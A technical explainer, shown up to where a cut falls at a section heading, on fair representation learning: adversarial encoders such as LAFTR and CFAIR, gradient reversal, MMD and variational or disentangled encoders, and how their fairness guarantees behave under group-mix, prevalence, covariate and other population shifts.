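# Fair representation learning with adversarial and disentangled encoders, and its reliability when test populations shift

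## What a fair representation is and how a test population can shift

Fair representation learning trains a function, called an encoder, to convert records about people into new features from which a sensitive attribute A, such as sex, race or age band, is hard to infer. The encoder turns an input X into a representation Z, and later models receive only Z. If Z contains no information about A, a model built on it cannot treat the groups differently, no matter who trains it or for what purpose.

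### The data owner's problem

The method suits an organisation that must hand sensitive data to people whose models it cannot inspect. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose engineering, sales and marketing teams all want to use its customer records. One trusted team encodes the records once and releases only the encoded version. If every team instead trained on the raw data under a fairness rule, someone would have to audit each model, and that work would grow with every new use.

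This division of roles goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In their example, an advertising network (the data owner) held browsing histories, and a credit card company (the vendor) used them to choose which offers to show. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, added that a vendor may be indifferent to fairness or may want to discriminate. An owner who guards against a vendor that wants to discriminate is also protected against an indifferent one, since a firm that pursues only accuracy will not discriminate more than one that is trying to.

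The case for encoding is weaker when one party controls both the data and the final model. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) argue in *10 Years of Fair Representations* that better-understood methods, such as adjusting a finished model's outputs, may then be preferable. They also argue that the separation between data owner and data user is the only advantage unique to fair representations.

Deleting the sensitive column does not prevent discrimination, because other columns can stand in for it. In the United States and elsewhere, postcodes predict ethnicity fairly well, so a model that never sees ethnicity can still sort people by it. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. They give redlining, the denial of financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, as a well-known form of discrimination based on it. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond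 traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, cites Amazon's free same-day delivery, which excluded predominantly black postcodes in some American cities when it launched. Outsiders do not know how Amazon chose the areas, but a rule based on location could produce that pattern without a race column in the data.

Removing the postcode too would not be enough. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that many features that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it accurately. Suppose two equally large groups differ on average by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. The best guess at a person's group from one feature is right 54% of the time. From a hundred features it is right 84% of the time, and from four hundred, which a browsing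 history easily holds, it is right 98% of the time.

### Learning the representation

The modern method began with *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which proposed learning an encoding that removes any information about group membership while keeping as much other information as possible. These aims compete because the same column often contains both kinds of information. A postcode, for example, gives some information about both ethnicity and income.

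Their encoder places K prototypes, v₁ to v_K, among the data points and assigns each person x to prototype k with a probability that falls with distance d:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Training moves the prototypes to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties. The fairness penalty averages each prototype's probability within each group and adds up the differences between the groups. The reconstruction penalty is the squared error in rebuilding a person's record from the prototypes. For the task penalty, each prototype has a number w_k between 0 and 1, the predicted chance of a positive label. The penalty grows as a person's weighted average of these numbers gets further from the true label.

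If the fairness penalty reaches zero, both groups have the same average probability for every prototype, and therefore the same average prediction for any choice of the w_k. Only the averages are guaranteed to match. A vendor who received each person's full list of probabilities and approved everyone whose prediction was above a cut-off could still approve the groups at different rates, because predictions with the same average can be spread differently in each group.

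Most later encoders keep the three parts and change how they compute them. In the general form given by Pouget and colleagues, training minimises

L = λ_f · L_fair + λ_y · L_task + λ_r · L_rec

where the λs are weights that the data owner sets. Adversarial encoders compute L_fair with a second network that tries to predict A from Z, while disentangled encoders gather A into a part of Z that the owner can drop. Many methods set λ_r to zero and rely on the task alone to keep Z useful. With λ_f and λ_r both at zero, what remains is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples and ignores fairness. It is the usual baseline in experiments.

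The choice of L_fair depends on what "no trace of the group" means. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, separate two conditions. Marginal invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group, P(Z | A) = P(Z). Class-conditional invariance requires this among people with the same true label Y, P(Z | Y, A) = P(Z | Y), so the overall distribution of Z can differ between groups if positive labels are more common in one of them.

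### Four ways to measure fairness

One can judge a representation's fairness directly, by trying to predict A from it, or by the decisions of a model built on it. There are several fairness criteria for decisions, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve (Ŷ = 1) or refuse (Ŷ = 0) a hundred applicants from each of two groups. Suppose the lender also knows who would have repaid (Y = 1), although a real lender never learns this about the people it refuses.

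| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 45 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 5 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 15 |
| Would default, refused | 12 | 35 |

**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The lender approves 80 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1, so the demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. First, a lender could satisfy the criterion by approving qualified applicants in one group and random applicants in the other. Second, the criterion rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups' repayment rates differ. In this example, a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 80 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, a gap of 30 percentage points, which is wider than the imperfect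 model's gap.

Hardt and colleagues proposed **equalized odds** in its place. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for both values of y, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among people who would repay, the lender approves 72 of 80 in group 0 and 45 of 50 in group 1, or 90% in each. Among those who would default, it approves 8 of 20 (40%) in group 0 and 15 of 50 (30%) in group 1. The model therefore fails equalized odds because its false positive rates differ by 10 points. Studies combine the two differences differently. Madras and colleagues add them, which gives 10 points here, whereas an average would give 5.

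**Equal opportunity** applies equalized odds only to people with the advantaged outcome. If that outcome is repaying, the rates for both groups are 90% and the lender passes. Papers differ on which label counts as advantaged. Madras and colleagues use Y = 0, and with that label the same lender fails by 10 points.

**Calibration by group** requires a risk score R to satisfy P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r in every group, so that in each group, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. A table of yes-or-no decisions allows only a coarser check, which Kilbertus notes is better called predictive parity. Of the approved applicants, 72 of 80 (90%) repay in group 0 and 45 of 60 (75%) in group 1. Of the refused applicants, 8 of 20 (40%) in group 0 and 5 of 40 (12.5%) in group 1 would have repaid. Approving an applicant is therefore less risky in group 0, and refusing one is more often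 a mistake there. Except in special cases, no model can meet all these criteria at once when the groups' repayment rates differ.

### How a population can shift

Ordinary training assumes that the training examples and the people the model is later used on come from one fixed distribution, and training a fair encoder usually relies on the same assumption. Let P be the joint distribution of X, A and Y in training, and Q their joint distribution in use. A shift is any difference between P and Q. Its effect on fairness depends on which part of the distribution changes.

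**Group-mix shift** changes the proportions of the groups, Q(A) ≠ P(A), while P(X, Y | A) stays fixed. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a population with a different share of women. Much of the literature calls this demographic shift.

**Prevalence shift** changes how common the positive label is within a group, so Q(Y | A) ≠ P(Y | A), while P(X | Y, A) stays fixed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, imagine a hospital that trains a disease model on records from 2019. By 2023, environmental conditions have made the disease more common in one group but not the other, while sick patients' data look the same as before. Parikh and colleagues mention revised diagnostic criteria that fit one group better, and a new contraceptive pill that affects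 only women. Researchers also create prevalence shift when they drop or duplicate cases to balance a dataset.

Standard label shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not, is too coarse for the hospital example because it ignores group membership. When the disease spreads in one group, that group makes up more of the sick, so sick patients overall look different, even though sick patients within each group look the same as before.

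**Correlation shift** changes the statistical link between A and Y. A model trained on a firm's old promotion records, from years when men rose much faster than women, may face an intake in which the two rates have drawn together. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, measure the link with the ordinary correlation coefficient ρ. For two groups and a yes-or-no label it works out as

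ρ = [P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)] × √( P(A = 1)P(A = 0) / (P(Y = 1)P(Y = 0)) )

If the overall shares of groups and labels are held constant, ρ is proportional to the difference in prevalence between groups, so correlation shift and prevalence shift overlap heavily. The lending table, where ρ is −0.31, shows that they are still distinct. If repayment fell by ten points in both groups, prevalence would shift substantially, but ρ would only move to −0.30. If group 1 shrank from half of the applicants to a tenth, with repayment rates unchanged, ρ would weaken to −0.21 without any prevalence shift.

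Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes, Q(X) ≠ P(X), while P(Y | X) stays fixed. In a recession, for example, more loan applicants have low incomes, but an applicant with a given income is as likely to repay as before. Work on fairness usually conditions on the group A as well, assuming that P(Y | X, A) stays fixed. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) also defines an asymmetric case in which the input distribution shifts for only one group. This can happen when the training data cover one group thoroughly and the other only in part, for instance only its younger members.

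Covariate shift assumes that P(Y | X, A) stays fixed, while prevalence shift assumes that P(X | Y, A) does. If P(X | Y, A) stays fixed and prevalence rises, Bayes' rule makes a positive label more likely for a person with the same ambiguous symptoms, so P(Y | X, A) must change. Prevalence shift is the more natural model when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift fits better when the features help cause the label. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) without a change in the distribution of the inputs. A new drug that alters how patients with the same readings fare would cause it, and *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that a prediction model can cause it too, once people act on its output.

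**Domain shift** occurs when data come from a new hospital, region, period or device, and any part of P(X, A, Y) may differ. Barrainkua and colleagues think most real shifts combine several such changes, and warn that a disease model that is fair in one hospital may be unfair in a hospital serving another community.

Shift is harder to handle when the test population includes **a group absent from training**, so that P(A = a) = 0 and Q(A = a) > 0. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, classes this as a change in the set of sensitive values, not only in their proportions. A lender would face it when expanding into a region with an immigrant community missing from its files. The fairness penalty compares only the groups in the training data, so nothing in training constrains where the encoder places members of the new group.

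### New populations, new tasks and the evidence on each

The literature uses the word "transfer" for both a change of population and a change of task, which makes the two easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital trains an encoder on its own patients with readmission as the label. Using the encoder to predict readmission at a second hospital changes only the population, while using it to predict length of stay for the first hospital's patients changes only the task. Pouget and colleagues use "transfer task" to mean a task that was unavailable during the encoder's training.

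Changing the task and changing the population affect an encoder differently. Exact marginal invariance is defined without reference to Y, so on the same population it holds for every task. A new task mainly threatens the representation's usefulness, since an encoder trained only for readmission may have discarded the information that predicts length of stay. A new population can break the invariance itself, so success on a transfer task is no evidence that an encoder will stay fair in another hospital.

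Several kinds of evidence bear on whether fairness and accuracy last. Proofs establish what must follow from a stated shift, but they usually assume an invariance that real encoders reach only approximately. Recovery tests fit a probe, a classifier trained on Z after the encoder is finished, to predict A. If the probe succeeds on fresh data, Z still contains group information, but if it fails, it may have been too weak. Benchmarks compare many encoders on the same records. Their training and test data usually come from a single population, so they measure how much accuracy is lost by making the encoder fair before any shift. With artificial images, researchers set the shape, colour and position of every object, so they can check whether an encoder has separated these known factors. Experiments that plant a bias or a shift in real data can tie a failure to its cause, although the planted change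 may be cleaner than any that occurs naturally. Comparisons across real hospitals, places and years are closest to the data owner's situation, but several parts of the distribution change at once, so these comparisons rarely reveal which change caused a failure.

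## How adversarial encoders remove a sensitive attribute

In adversarial training, the second network, or adversary, learns to predict A from Z, while the encoder learns to make those predictions worse. If the best possible adversary does no better than chance, Z contains no information about A.

### From domains to groups

The method comes from domain adaptation, the problem of making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give the example of someone who has labelled film reviews but needs to classify book reviews. They relied on a theorem that bounds a classifier's error on the book reviews. The bound adds its error on the film reviews to a measure of how different the two sets look, plus terms for sample size and for how well any single classifier could handle both. The measure of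 difference is the H-divergence:

d_H = 2 × max over η in H of |P(η(X) = 1 | film) − P(η(X) = 1 | book)|

H is the set of classifiers under consideration. The divergence is 0 if no classifier in H can distinguish the two sets, and 2 if one separates them perfectly. Ganin and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce features from which a second network could not distinguish film reviews from book reviews.

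Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the two domains with two groups of people. They showed that the demographic parity gap of any classifier in H is at most half the H-divergence between the groups' representations. They tested the idea on American hospital records and on Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They tried 100 settings of their encoder and of Zemel and colleagues' prototype method on each of five random splits, and scored each result by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap. Their encoder scored higher on both datasets at every t they tried from 0 to 3, although on the hospital records the difference was statistically significant only up to about t = 2.

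Replacing domains with groups also changed what the method protects against. Ganin and colleagues' network trains on unlabelled examples from the population where it will be used, whereas a fair encoder usually has data only from its training population.

### The four networks of LAFTR

Madras and colleagues developed this design into LAFTR, short for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. It has four parts:

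- The encoder f turns X into Z. It can also take A as an input.
- The classifier g predicts the label Y from Z.
- The decoder k rebuilds X from Z and A.
- The adversary h predicts A from Z.

The decoder receives A directly, so Z does not need to carry A for reconstruction. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) uses the same arrangement with a variational autoencoder (a probabilistic encoder and decoder) and extends it to attributes with many categories or continuous values.

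LAFTR's training looks for

min over f, g, k and max over h of E[ α·L_C(g(Z), Y) + β·L_Dec(k(Z, A), X) + γ·L_Adv(h(Z), A) ]

L_C is the classification loss, L_Dec is the reconstruction error, and L_Adv is the adversary's score, which rises as its predictions improve. The weights α, β and γ correspond to λ_y, λ_r and λ_f in the general form given earlier. Edwards and Storkey assign the same letters differently, using β for the fairness term and γ for the task, so the meaning of a published "γ = 1" depends on which notation the paper uses.

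Each training step uses a small batch of records, 64 in Madras and colleagues' experiments. The step first adjusts f, g and k to lower the total while the adversary h is fixed, then adjusts h to raise L_Adv while the other three are fixed. After training, the owner keeps only the encoder. For tasks unknown in advance, Madras and colleagues set β to 1 and found that dropping the classifier (α = 0) worked better.

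### Gradient reversal

Ganin and colleagues' method avoids the alternation by updating every network in one pass. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how a small change in each weight would affect it. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass it leaves Z unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the adversary's gradient by a negative number before that gradient reaches the encoder. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) gives the multiplier as −λ, where λ sets the strength of the fairness pressure. The encoder's weights θ then change by the rule

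θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ·∂L_A/∂θ)

where μ is the step size and L_A is the adversary's prediction loss. Suppose that raising one encoder weight lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training on both losses would raise the weight. With reversal and λ = 1, the expression in brackets is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the weight falls: the encoder gives up some accuracy to make A harder to predict. With λ = 0.5 it is −0.05, and the weight still rises.

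The adversary receives the normal gradient and keeps improving. Standard software can run the whole system as a single network, which explains much of the method's popularity.

### What the adversary's score guarantees

For demographic parity, LAFTR's adversary maximises

L_Adv = P(h = 0 | A = 0) + P(h = 1 | A = 1) − 1

The adversary's score is its accuracy in group 0 plus its accuracy in group 1, minus one. The score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Madras and colleagues proved that the best adversary's score is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on the representation Z.

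The proof builds an adversary from the classifier. For any classifier that approves a share p₀ of group 0 and a smaller or equal share p₁ of group 1, the adversary guesses "group 0" for everyone approved and "group 1" for everyone refused. It is right about p₀ of group 0 and 1 − p₁ of group 1, so it scores p₀ + (1 − p₁) − 1 = p₀ − p₁, which is the classifier's gap. The best adversary scores at least as much. If the classifier approves a larger share of group 1, the same argument works with the guesses swapped. The lender in the earlier example approved 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so the matching adversary scores 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2.

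Suppose the best possible adversary is right 60% of the time in each group. Its score is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so no classifier on Z can have a gap above 20 percentage points. If the adversary used in training is right only 52% of the time in each group, its score is 0.04, but this limits the gap to 4 points only if no other adversary can score higher. If another network could reach 60%, a vendor could approve people according to that network's guesses and produce a gap of 20 points.

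The best adversary in a family of models bounds the gap of every classifier in that family, provided the family also contains each model with its answers reversed. Ganin and colleagues state a similar condition for domains, that the models available to the domain classifier should include those available to the label predictor. LAFTR's adversary for the Adult dataset had only one hidden layer of eight units, and a vendor could easily train a larger model.

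For equalized odds the adversary also receives Y, and its score adds up the results for each label:

L_Adv = Σ over y of [ P(h = 0 | A = 0, Y = y) + P(h = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) ] − 2

Applying the same argument to each label separately shows that the best score bounds the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in true positive rates. In the lending example, the lender approves 90% of the people who would repay in both groups, so approval doesn't reveal which group they belong to. Among those who would default, it approves 40% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. An adversary that guesses "group 0" for approved defaulters and "group 1" for rejected ones is therefore right about 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. Its total score is 0.1, the same as the lender's equalized odds gap. For equal opportunity, the owner keeps only the terms for one label.

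Edwards and Storkey used cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities, which averages over people and so gives larger groups more weight. Madras and colleagues constructed a case where this fails. Group 0 makes up 95% of the population, and Z is a single digit that equals 1 for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. Most people with Z = 1 still belong to group 0, so the most accurate guess is always "group 0", which scores 0 on Madras and colleagues' own measure. Guessing "group 1" whenever Z = 1 scores 0.368, and a vendor that refused everyone with Z = 1 would create a gap of that size between the groups' refusal rates. The example somewhat overstates the weakness of cross-entropy, because the adversary is trained on its predicted probabilities, which do differ between the two values of Z. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their own score, which they train as an absolute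 error, can be difficult to optimise.

### An adversary that receives only the prediction

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, connect the adversary to the model's output instead of its internal features. The adversary receives the prediction Ŷ for demographic parity, and both Ŷ and Y for equalized odds. With so little input, a very simple adversary can come close to the best possible one. They change the predictor's weights W in the direction opposite to

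∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α·∇L_A

where L_P is the predictor's loss and L_A is the adversary's. The middle term removes the part of the accuracy step that lies along the adversary's gradient, since that part could help the adversary. The last term actively raises the adversary's loss.

On Adult, enforcing equalized odds this way lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false negative rate went from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and from 36.7% to 43.5% for men, while the false positive rate went from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. Neither remaining difference between women and men was statistically significant. Much of the convergence came from added errors. The new model correctly identified only two more high-earning women, while it wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners and missed 222 more high-earning men. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.4% for women and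 from 82.6% to 82.1% for men.

Zhang and colleagues also give an artificial example in which a model hides A by using A as an input. A measurement u averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Ordinary training produced a score of about 0.7u + 0.7A, while training with an adversary produced 0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6. Subtracting 0.6A cancels the group difference in u, which would have remained if A had only been deleted. The cancellation depends on the groups' averages differing by exactly 1. If the difference shrank to 0.5 in a new population, the corrected score would favour group 0 by 0.3, as much as 0.6u alone would favour group 1. An encoder that receives A, as LAFTR's can, could learn the same kind of correction.

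Madras and colleagues point out that using an ideal adversary that sees only the model's predictions amounts to adding the model's own fairness gap to its loss. This constrains only that model, and the underlying features can still encode A. In their tests on new prediction tasks, an adversary with access to Z gave much fairer results on average than one limited to predictions. The predictions-only adversary still suits an organisation that controls the final model and does not plan to release Z.

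### A separate adversary for each label

Marginal invariance forces every classifier on Z to satisfy demographic parity, even where the groups' true rates differ. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) aim instead for class-conditional invariance, which makes every such classifier satisfy equalized odds. Their method, CFAIR, trains one adversary on people with Y = 0 and another on people with Y = 1, while the equalized-odds version of LAFTR uses a single adversary that receives Y.

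CFAIR and LAFTR both give the groups equal weight. CFAIR's adversaries minimise the balanced error rate, which is the sum of the error rates in the two groups, and LAFTR's score for a given label is one minus that sum. In practice, Zhao and colleagues minimise cross-entropy with each group weighted by the inverse of its share. This weighting handles the imbalance in Madras and colleagues' example and keeps a loss that is easier to train. On Adult, the CFAIR-EO variant, which differs from LAFTR mainly in its two adversaries and its cross-entropy loss, reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR.

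The full CFAIR also applies the balanced error rate to the prediction of Y. On Adult, error rates for men and women differed by about 12 points under every other method, and by almost nothing under CFAIR at its highest fairness weight. But the total error rose, because only a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners and balancing gives errors on them extra weight. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, 47% have the positive label, and CFAIR lost the least accuracy of the fair methods.

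### The data the adversary learns from

Organisations often know the sensitive attribute for only a few people, so the adversary may have to learn from a small sample while the classifier learns from everyone. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how the choice of sample affects the result by varying its size and its mix of sexes and incomes. They used gradient reversal on the Adult dataset and averaged ten runs for each setting. Without an adversary, their model was 82.3% accurate and had a demographic parity gap of 19.1 points.

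Samples with equal numbers of men and women had a much stronger effect than samples that matched the full data, which was two-thirds men. The fairness gaps were smaller on every measure and the results varied less between runs, but accuracy fell further. When the groups are the same size, ordinary cross-entropy gives both groups equal weight, so this result is consistent with the weakness Madras and colleagues later described. In most settings, even 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on fairness.

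The mix of incomes in the sample determined which fairness measures improved. The gap in true positive rates narrowed most with a sample of high earners, and the gap in false positive rates with a sample of low earners. Samples with both high and low earners improved all the measures.

The mixed sample that Beutel and colleagues associate with demographic parity matches that criterion exactly only if each group's share of positive labels is the same in the sample as in the population. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women. A perfect classifier would label half of each sex as high earners, so its predictions would not help an adversary predict a person's sex. On the full Adult data, the same classifier would label 31% of men and 11% of women as high earners. The encoder's fairness therefore applies to the population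 that the adversary's sample represents, which may differ even from the rest of the training data.

### What makes training go wrong

The theoretical guarantees assume that training reaches a solution. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires loss functions with a convenient shape, which they acknowledge neural networks usually lack. They call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", and their own training quickly diverged when they chose settings badly.

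A common problem is an imbalance between the encoder and the adversary. Edwards and Storkey note that a very accurate adversary gives the encoder only weak gradients, while a very inaccurate one gives it uninformative gradients. In their experiments, it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when its accuracy passed 90% and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%.

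A weak or lagging adversary is the more dangerous case because its failure to predict A can be mistaken for removal. The encoder can move information about A into a form the adversary has not yet learned to detect, so the adversary's score falls even though A is still in Z. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may still find bias in features trained against a weak one, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. Researchers have to train new probes on the finished encoder's output to check whether A was removed or only hidden.

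Training can also circle around a solution without settling on it. In a minimal model, let c be the difference between the groups' averages in Z, let w be the weight the adversary puts on that difference, and let the adversary's score be c × w. With step size η, the encoder lowers the score by updating c ← c − ηw, and the adversary raises it by updating w ← w + ηc. The solution is c = w = 0. If both numbers change at once, as they do under gradient reversal, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, they are 2.7 times as far away after 200 steps as at the start. If the updates alternate, the numbers keep circling. Real loss functions are more complicated and can damp this motion, and the 2022 method adds explicit damping.

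This instability appears in repeated experiments. In *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018) trained a logistic regression on features from Beutel and colleagues' adversarial model. Its accuracy on Adult was 81.8 ± 2.1%, compared with 85.1 ± 0.2% on the original data, and its gap in true positive rates was 5.9 ± 4.6 points, compared with 9.2 ± 2.3. With the adversarial features, the spread in the gap is almost as large as the gap itself, so a single training run is weak evidence that the method works.

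The owner has no theory for choosing the size of γ. Madras and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 4, while Zhao and colleagues tried values up to 1,000 for their equivalent weight on Adult. Edwards and Storkey found that the parity gap fell roughly in proportion to the relative weight of the fairness term, until more weight made little difference. Too much weight can also make the representation useless, because an encoder that gives everyone the same Z is perfectly fair. Madras and colleagues saved their encoder every 50 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest sum of error and fairness gap on validation data. If the validation data come from the training population, tuning an encoder this way fits the trade-off between accuracy and fairness to that population.

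Zhang and colleagues found that models trained for equalized odds often ended up closer to demographic parity. They reduced this problem by gradually increasing the adversary's weight, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while shrinking the predictor's step size.

Small groups make every estimate noisier. High-earning women make up about 3.7% of the Adult dataset, so a random batch of 64 people contains between two and three of them on average, and about 9% of batches contain none. If the objective weights each combination of group and label equally, those few people determine a large part of the gradient. If a group made up 1% of the data and one in ten of its members had a positive label, only about one batch in sixteen would include a member with that label.

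### Matching distributions without an adversary

Some encoders replace the adversary with a formula that measures how much the groups' representations differ. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, start from a variational autoencoder whose design assumes that Z and A are independent. Information about A can still leak into Z when A is correlated with the label, because Z has to carry information about the label. They therefore add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

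MMD = ‖ mean of ψ(Z) in group 0 − mean of ψ(Z) in group 1 ‖²

If ψ(Z) is just Z, the penalty measures only the difference between the groups' averages. With a richer set of functions, it also measures differences in the spread and shape of their distributions, and with a suitable set, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Louizos and colleagues approximate such a set with 500 random functions to reduce computation.

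MMD needs no second network, so it avoids the problem of an adversary that learns too slowly or cycles instead of converging. A small MMD can still be misleading. Madras and colleagues compared two encoders with almost the same MMD. A separately trained network predicted age band with 78.7% accuracy from one encoder's output and 76.1% from the other's, while always guessing the larger group gives about 74%.

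*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the adversary with a penalty based on distance covariance, which measures whether people with similar representations also tend to have similar sensitive attributes. Distance covariance is zero only when the two are independent, and it also works for continuous attributes. The method came first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness against methods that included CFAIR-EO and a cross-entropy version of LAFTR. But its class-conditional penalty weights each label by the fourth power of its share of the data. With the mix of labels in the Adult dataset, high earners would receive only about 1% of the weight, so the penalty would do little to equalise true positive rates.

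Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, apply gradient reversal to models that make predictions on a new table from a few labelled examples, without further training. During pretraining on artificial tables, they pick a random column as the sensitive attribute and train a second output to predict it through a gradient reversal layer. Training a separate adversary for each table would require far more computation. A bank can later mark sex as the sensitive attribute in its examples and get fairer predictions immediately. Across 120 tasks from American census surveys and 12 from other sources, fairness improved by 32–75% and accuracy fell by 2–11% relative to the strongest comparable model without a fairness objective. Because the adversary never trains on the bank's own customers, its pretraining score does not bound the gap between groups of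 those customers.

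## How disentangled encoders separate out a sensitive attribute

A disentangled encoder represents separate underlying factors, such as a person's age and income, in separate coordinates or blocks of coordinates. It confines the sensitive attribute to a few coordinates that the owner can drop, whereas an adversarial encoder is trained to remove the attribute. Most disentangled encoders are variational autoencoders with extra terms in the training objective.

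### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a record x into a short code z and a decoder that rebuilds x from z. Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder does not give each record a single fixed code. For each coordinate j it outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, and the code is a random draw from that normal distribution:

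z_j = μ_j + σ_j·ε_j

where ε_j is a fresh standard normal random number. Writing the draw this way puts all the randomness into ε, so backpropagation can still find how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this the reparameterisation trick.

Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good reconstruction, since p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original record. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. q(z | x) is the distribution of codes for this record, and p(z), the prior, is a fixed distribution, usually with independent standard normal coordinates. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data.

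For each coordinate, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If a coordinate has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every record, its KL term is zero and it carries no information. A coordinate that places a record precisely, at μ = 1.5 with σ = 0.2, adds a penalty of 2.25, so it is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

### Pressure towards independent coordinates

The VAE objective does not determine which coordinate carries which factor. A variant called β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1, which pushes the coordinates towards independence. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain why this also makes reconstruction worse. Averaged over all records, the KL term splits into two parts:

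average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between record and code, which measures how much one reveals about the other and is zero when they are independent. q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Only the second part, which contains q(z), encourages the code's coordinates to be independent, but β scales the penalty on both parts, so the encoder also discards information about the record.

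Kim and Mnih's own method, FactorVAE, leaves the KL term alone and subtracts γ times a separate penalty, the total correlation:

TC = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(z_d) )

Total correlation measures how far the actual distribution of codes is from the one they would have if each coordinate kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. It is zero only when the coordinates are independent. For two normally distributed coordinates with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.02 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.51 at ρ = 0.8.

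Calculating total correlation exactly would take too long on a large dataset, so FactorVAE estimates it. It takes a batch of codes and shuffles each coordinate's values among the records independently, which breaks any dependence between coordinates. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. If D is its estimate of the probability that a code is real, the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over real codes approximates the total correlation. The encoder learns to reduce this average.

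FactorVAE therefore also trains against an adversary, but this one never receives the sensitive attribute. As with other adversaries, a discriminator that is too weak underestimates the dependence that remains, here among the code's dimensions. Even an accurate estimate near zero doesn't show that the code is useful, because a code of pure noise also has zero total correlation. Kim and Mnih therefore consider low total correlation meaningful only if the code still allows good reconstruction.

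### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

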